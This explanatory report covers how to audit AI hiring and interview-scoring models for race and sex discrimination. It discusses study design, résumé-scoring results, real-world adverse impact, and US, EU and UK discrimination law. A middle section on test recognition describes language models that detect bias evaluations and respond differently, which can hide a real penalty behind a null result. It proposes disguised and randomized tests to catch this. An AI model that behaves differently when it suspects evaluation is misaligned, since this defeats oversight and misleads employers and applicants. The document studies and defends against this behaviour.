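The reversal came from how the names were assigned to applications, not from the rewording. To save requests, the researchers had combined each application with only some of the names, and the Black names happened to get weaker applications, which had received lower ratings even under the original wording. The reversal disappeared once every application had the same number of names from each group. An auditor who analyses only part of the data, or loses some of it, should check that both groups still have the same base items.

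The study has limits that more requests would not remove. It used only 12 base files in each field, and it signalled race and sex only through names, so some models may have missed those signals. It also allowed ties, so it does not show what happens when a model has to put identical candidates in order. When the researchers ran Lukk's original aid requests on their five models, both estimates were in the same direction as the published results, but neither was clearly different from zero.

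### When the model recognizes a test

Vohra and Ravikiran's undisguised lists, in which one application appeared under four names, always ended in ties. Lists in which otherwise identical candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood also ended in ties. These lists could not reveal a preference, so every ranking estimate had to come from the disguised ones. The models may have been reacting to a test, or just giving identical applications identical ranks.

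When asked open-ended questions, the models usually identified the undisguised lists as bias tests, but they rarely identified the disguised lists that way and never did so for applications they had seen one at a time. Results from *EvalDetectBench* (2026) suggest that models have a general ability to recognize tests, since leading models distinguished evaluations from ordinary use well above chance.

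Lukk found a similar pattern when models divided $10,000 among people asking for aid. When the requests differed only in names that signalled race, the typical model split the money equally every time. With disguised lists, it did so only 2 percent of the time, and the average gap between White and other applicants grew from $36 to $121.

Lukk suggests that the models may have recognized the test or learned in training how to answer similar ones, but also that equal shares may be correct for identical requests. The models rarely split the money equally when people's needs had different causes, which Lukk takes as a sign that equal splitting is specific to race and sex. However, many people would consider the cause of someone's need a good reason to give more or less. The hobbies and neighbourhoods that Vohra and Ravikiran used are a fairer comparison, and there the models treated otherwise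 identical candidates equally whatever the difference was.

### What recognition does to a null result

If the model recognises that it is being tested, this can violate perception sufficiency, the assumption that an edit affects the score only through what the model perceives about the person. Suppose one version of an application states that the applicant is Black, and the model infers from this that it is being tested for bias and adds 2 points. If perceiving the applicant as Black also lowers the score by 2 points, the two effects cancel and the audit finds no difference. The added points violate the assumption because they come from an inference about the request rather than the applicant.

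If the model recognizes both versions and adds the same amount to each, the additions cancel out. But recognition may also change how the model responds to race. Suppose perceived race costs 2 points in ordinary use and nothing in a recognized test, and the model recognizes both versions of 60 percent of the clips. The audit then finds an average effect of

0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 0 = −0.8 points.

If the model recognized every clip, the audit would find no effect. That result would be correct for the test but wrong for the employer's real applicants, and adding clips would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

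Scoring each version on its own removes the most obvious clue that the model is being tested, which is two otherwise identical applicants side by side. The auditor should also use realistic recordings and send them through the employer's usual system, mixed with ordinary ones. In separate sessions, the auditor can ask the model an open-ended question about what each request is for, and include real applications as a control.

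An auditor can check whether the model's recognition of the test affects the result by making the test more obvious in a random half of the clips. If the effect of race is smaller in that half, recognition is probably suppressing it, and a null result from the audit should not reassure the employer. Simply comparing the clips that the model recognized as tests with those it did not is not enough, because they may differ in other ways, such as the quality of the edit.

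### What the audit report must contain

A reader should be able to repeat the audit and judge whether its result is precise enough to be useful. The report therefore needs to include:

- the exact effect that the audit set out to estimate, with any weights
- the source of the base items, the cues, the editing tools and the number of edits rejected in each group
- the model version returned with each score, the dates, the settings and the full instructions
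- uptake for each group and each direction of the edit, and the results of the null edits
- the numbers of base items, of names, faces or voices, and of repeated scores, with the number of missing answers in each group
- the plan, proof of its date and every later departure from it
- each planned result with its interval, including those that were not significant, and the correction for multiple tests
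- the smallest effect that the audit could reliably detect, the equivalence margin with the reason for choosing it, and the results of any planted disparities
- evidence on whether the model recognized the test
- the data and code, as far as privacy allows

A report must give the model version and the date of the audit, because a result can go out of date quickly. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, three were no longer available in the same way. The fourth, GPT-4.1, still had the same name, but its pattern of preferences had changed significantly. Facchini had not recorded which version produced each answer in the first round, and so could not tell whether the vendor had replaced the model or only changed how it ran. A report should also say what would make a new audit necessary, such as an update by the vendor or a change in the employer's instructions.

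## What a result shows about discrimination

Suppose the interview model's scores fall by 2 points when it perceives an applicant as Black, and the edits passed every check. The auditor can conclude that perceived race changes the model's scores on recordings like the ones tested. That is evidence of direct discrimination, but it doesn't show how many people the model has harmed, and it may not be enough to win a lawsuit.

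### What a positive result leaves open

To estimate the harm, the auditor needs the real applicants' scores as well as the size of the penalty. Suppose the company invites everyone who scores at least 60, and 1,000 Black applicants apply. Those who would have scored 60 or 61 without the penalty lose an invitation, and there could be 30 of them or none.

The audit also doesn't show how the model acquired the penalty. Managers may have marked Black applicants down in the past interviews that the model learned from, or the developer may have built on a larger model that already associated race with competence. Either could produce the same 2-point penalty. To tell them apart, someone would have to inspect the training data or retrain the model without part of it.

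### What a null result leaves open

A precise null result, from clips on which the model registered the change, is good evidence that the model gives perceived race little or no weight. But the model may still disadvantage a group through a proxy, a feature that stands in for race because it is correlated with race. Removing race from the data does not prevent this. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) points out that a model can effectively recreate race from other attributes. If the auditor changes only the face, a proxy such as a home address is the same in both versions, so the comparison can't show its effect.

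The model may also make more mistakes about one group. Suppose its speech recognition garbles an accent that is more common among Black applicants, so it turns away 20 percent of well-qualified Black applicants but only 10 percent of well-qualified White ones. Editing the face doesn't change the transcript. To find this problem, the auditor needs an independent measure of who is well qualified.

Finally, an audit of the model's scores does not detect discrimination by the people who use them. A manager choosing between two applicants who both scored 65 may still prefer the White one.

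### Two models for one company

Suppose 1,000 White and 1,000 Black people apply to the company. Eighty percent of the White applicants and 60 percent of the Black applicants have a steady work record. The Black applicants give slightly better answers, worth an average of 65 points, compared with 62 for the White applicants.

The company tries two models. Model A uses only the work record and invites everyone with a steady one. Model B scores only the answers, then subtracts 3 points if it perceives the applicant as Black.

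| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing perceived race | None | −3 points |
| Outcome for White applicants | 80% invited | Average score of 62 |
| Outcome for Black applicants | 60% invited | Average score of 62 |

Model A passes the perception audit but invites Black applicants only three-quarters as often as White ones. Model B fails the audit even though its average scores for the two groups are equal. An employer who ran only the audit, or only compared the groups' results, would miss the problem with one of the models.

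### Effects that cancel out

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, looked for such patterns in language models that score résumés. They wanted applicants whose characteristics occur together as they do in the US population, so they sampled working people aged 18 to 44 from a national survey. They added years of experience estimated from a second survey, and names from Social Security and census records. A program then turned each profile into a résumé by fixed rules, producing 60,884 résumés for nurses, teachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers.

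Models scored each résumé from 0 to 100 after receiving it as text, as an image or as an image with a computer-generated portrait. Five occupations, three formats, two attributes (sex and race) and four models per format gave 120 cases.

Yu and colleagues split the total effect of sex or race into a direct effect, an effect through qualifications (education and experience) and an effect through proxies (name and state). Qualifications and proxies can influence each other, so they averaged over the two orders in which one could change them. For sex, let m(q, p) be the average score when sex is set to male, qualifications are distributed as they are for sex q, and proxies as they are for sex p. With M for men and F for women,

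qualification effect = ½ {[m(M, M) − m(F, M)] + [m(M, F) − m(F, F)]},

proxy effect = ½ {[m(M, M) − m(M, F)] + [m(F, M) − m(F, F)]}.

These add up to m(M, M) − m(F, F), the whole indirect effect. The direct effect is the difference between m(F, F) and the average score for women.

The table shows three of the results for text résumés. A positive number favours men.

| Model and occupation | Direct | Proxies | Qualifications | Total |
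|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, software developers | −0.88 | −0.78 | +1.63 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1, teachers | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.83 | +0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accountants | +5.25 | −6.21 | +2.03 | +1.08 |

For software developers, GPT-4o-mini gave men and women almost the same average score. Men gained from their qualifications but lost about as much through proxies and the direct effect of gender. Yu and colleagues found that significant direct and indirect effects cancelled out like this in 6 of 120 cases. In another 6, including Llama's scores for teachers, only qualifications had a significant effect, and in a further 6 only proxies did. Qualifications and proxies both had significant effects in 53 cases.

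Yu and colleagues found significant direct effects in 49 of the 80 cases without a portrait, and concluded that the models had inferred sex or race from the rest of the résumé. But in these résumés sex can affect only the name, state, education and experience, so the direct effect would be zero if all four were truly fixed. The calculation fixed them only roughly, by sorting first names into groups such as male-typical and female-typical, and states into four regions. Some of the "direct" effect is therefore probably an effect of names that the groups did not capture. The large, opposite numbers for accountants also suggest that the method did not fully separate a person's sex from the name that signals it. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a model with a known, planted bias.

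An audit that swaps names would measure a different "direct effect" from the one in *PopResume*. The auditor changes a cue that *PopResume* counts as a proxy, keeps the qualifications fixed and attributes the result to perceived sex. The two effects should not be compared as if they were the same quantity.

The portraits come closer to a perception audit, because they gave the models a new cue. In 8 of 20 comparisons, adding a portrait noticeably increased the direct effect. The largest change was in InternVL2's scores for construction labourers, where the advantage for men rose from 0.14 to 7.36 points. The portraits may also have differed in hairstyle or glasses, so perceived sex may not explain all of that increase.

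### Unequal outcomes in real applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied what happened to real job applicants, using records from pymetrics, whose software assesses people through online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. For each position, a model compared the applicant's play with that of current employees and either recommended the applicant or did not.

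The researchers used the impact ratio, a standard measure in US employment practice:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most selected group.

A ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant counts as adverse impact. This is known as the four-fifths rule.

| Group | Recommended | Ratio across all applications | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
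| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

Every group passes when the applications are pooled, but applicants compete for particular jobs, and pooling can hide large differences between those jobs. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall rates could still be equal. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and corrected for the number of tests. They found that 26 percent of applications from Black applicants and 15 percent of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact against the applicant's own group. If everyone who applied to those positions had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have succeeded at this stage.

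A perception audit would have had almost nothing to edit here, because the games do not overtly reveal the player's race. The vendor also tried to remove bias from each model before using it. The differences must have come from how people played, for whatever reason.

The study doesn't show that the models were unlawful or made poor recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and they couldn't see how employers used the recommendations. About 60 percent of applicants didn't report their race, and the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants did, so they expect they undercounted adverse impact.

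Their data also show why a penalty in one model can do more harm than an audit of one employer would suggest. Forty-two of the models served more than one company, so an applicant whom one vendor's software scores unfairly may meet similar software at the next employer. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent received no recommendation at all, more than one would expect if the decisions were independent. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, rejections followed the pattern of independent decisions.

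### United States law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which resembles direct discrimination, from disparate impact, which resembles indirect discrimination.

Evidence from edited inputs answers the but-for question the court asked in *Carson*. But Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, note that disparate treatment requires either intentional discrimination or an explicit classification by the protected attribute. An employer that bought the interview model may not have known that it responded to race, and the audit doesn't show what the employer intended. If the employer kept using the model after receiving a convincing audit, a plaintiff would have a better argument about intent.

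Disparate impact does not depend on intent. As *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) recounts, the Supreme Court developed the idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The Court held that an employer may not use a practice that excludes Black workers unless it is related to job performance. Plaintiffs first show unequal outcomes, often with the four-fifths rule, and the employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity.

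Federal policy has turned against disparate impact claims. Executive Order 14281 of 2025 directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to remove disparate impact from its enforcement work. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), this makes it harder for the agency to act against hiring technology that discriminates unintentionally. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced its opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. In its view, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. A plaintiff must prove that the specific practice caused the unequal outcomes and identify an equally effective alternative that would reduce them.

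Former EEOC leaders replied that Supreme Court decisions have long allowed both parts of Title VII to operate together. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports their complaint that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The EEOC also planned to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

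Title VII is still in force. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) says employers will remain liable for disparate impact even if the guidelines disappear. The law firm Ogletree adds that the government may now use the same outcome statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination.

An audit with edited inputs cannot establish disparate impact, because it does not measure how real groups fare. But it could help plaintiffs prove what causes a disparity and that a workable alternative exists, as the Justice Department wants them to do. If the penalty disappears when the interview model receives only the sound, the picture is at least part of the cause. If the sound-only scores also predict job performance as well as the scores with the picture, scoring without the picture is a workable alternative.

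### Direct discrimination in EU and UK law

European law suits this kind of evidence better. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) explains that direct discrimination in the EU requires no intent or moral wrongdoing. UK law doesn't require intent either, according to *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024). A decision-maker generally cannot justify direct discrimination, whereas it can defend indirect discrimination as a proportionate way of reaching a legitimate aim.

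Weerts and colleagues conclude from the case law that the protected attribute must have had a significant influence on the outcome. It need not be the only reason for the treatment, or even the main one. They also expect a lower score from an algorithm to be the usual form of less favourable treatment. The audit measures the attribute's influence on the score, but no court has said how many points would be significant.

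The law also protects people whose attribute the decision-maker gets wrong. Section 13 of the UK's Equality Act 2010 covers less favourable treatment "because of a protected characteristic", and the characteristic need not be the victim's own. In 2019 the Court of Appeal applied this to a police officer with some hearing loss. She was not disabled, but a police force rejected her because it believed her hearing would eventually limit her work. The EU's Racial Equality Directive refers to treatment "on grounds of racial or ethnic origin", which could also cover mistaken perceptions. A White applicant whom the interview model perceives as Black could therefore have a claim, so the perceived attribute is the right one for an auditor to change.

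Courts in both systems often ask the but-for question, but it doesn't settle every case. Weerts and colleagues describe a woman whose manager dismissed her after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that he would not have dismissed her but for her sex. The tribunal disagreed, finding that he dismissed her because the relationship had broken down and that her sex was only part of the background. Evidence from edited inputs largely avoids this difficulty because the edit changes what the model perceives during scoring and leaves the applicant's history alone. A difference in score therefore cannot come from sex or race as background.

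A claimant still has to show that the model treated them worse, and an average over 1,000 other people is indirect evidence of that. If the claimant's own recording still exists, an expert could edit it to change the attribute the model perceives, then have the same version of the model score the original and the edited copy several times each.

### Close proxies

Some features are so closely tied to an attribute that European courts treat a decision based on them as direct discrimination. The standard example is pregnancy, which is tied to sex. In such cases, UK judges ask whether everyone whom the rule disadvantages has the protected attribute. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 had to pay while women of the same age did not, so everyone the rule disadvantaged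 because of the different pension ages was a man. The rule therefore discriminated directly by sex, even though it did not affect most men.

The EU's Court of Justice has been less strict and less predictable. In *WABE*, it held that a workplace ban on all visible signs of belief was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on large, conspicuous ones could be, because some religions require a head covering. In *Jyske Finans*, it refused to treat country of birth as inseparable from ethnic origin.

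Weerts and colleagues suggest separating proxy capacity, which is how closely a feature is tied to the protected attribute, from proxy use, which is whether the feature changes the model's decision. An auditor can measure capacity in data about real people. In a well-known set of US census records, the "relationship" feature scored only 0.27 for association with sex, on a scale where 1 means the two are interchangeable. Yet virtually everyone listed as "husband" was male. A weak overall association can hide one value that identifies a group almost perfectly, so the auditor should check each value separately.

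Edited inputs are well suited to testing proxy use, because the auditor can add a headscarf or a mention of pregnancy and see whether the score changes. Proxies that nobody thinks to edit are harder to find, especially combinations of features. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that later admitted girls. An applicant who attended it could be of either sex, but one who attended it and is over a certain age must be a man.

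### Guessing a relevant trait from race

Suppose the interview model lowers a Black applicant's score because it has learned to associate perceived race with leaving a job within a year. An employer has a legitimate interest in how long people stay. Is the lower score direct discrimination?

One view is that the model plainly discriminates when it scores two applicants with the same answers differently because it perceives different races. The Black applicant may intend to stay for ten years but still gets a lower score because of a statistic about other people. Courts have taken this view when decision-makers used an attribute openly. In *Test-Achats*, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the use of gender to set insurance premiums, although gender helps to predict claims. In 1978, the US Supreme Court similarly ruled that Los Angeles could not make women pay more into a pension fund on the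 ground that women live longer on average.

On the other view, the model responds to the risk that an applicant will leave, and race is only evidence of that risk. A White applicant with the same predicted risk would receive the same score. The effect of race therefore passes through a job-related trait, much like the qualification effect in *PopResume*, and an employer should have the chance to justify it like any other indirect effect. Supporters of this view can point out that the penalty should vanish once both applicants give reliable evidence of how long they will stay.

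The comparison with qualifications is weaker than it looks, because a prediction made from race is the model's own inference and changes when the perceived race changes. The years of experience on a résumé are a fact about the applicant and stay the same whatever race the model perceives. This difference makes the first view more convincing for a perception audit, in which the applicant's real traits are identical in both versions. If stating the trait removes the penalty, the employer can fix the problem by asking applicants for the missing information.

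### What hiring audits have to measure

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools that includes calculating the impact ratio. For tools that give scores, the city's rules base this ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The law requires employers to publish the results but sets no passing mark.

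This audit could miss direct discrimination. The invented company's Model B would have an impact ratio close to 1 if its scores were spread similarly in both groups, even though it takes 3 points from every applicant it perceives as Black. Model A would have a ratio of 0.75 without responding to perceived race. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's example calculation appears to pool data from different positions and employers, which is what made the disparities in their own data disappear. They also cite research showing that employers have a lot of freedom to decide that the law does not apply to them.

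The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk by default, so their providers must manage risks and examine data for bias. It does not prescribe a single statistic like the impact ratio. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. A provider could include a perception audit in its risk management, alongside outcome data for each position.
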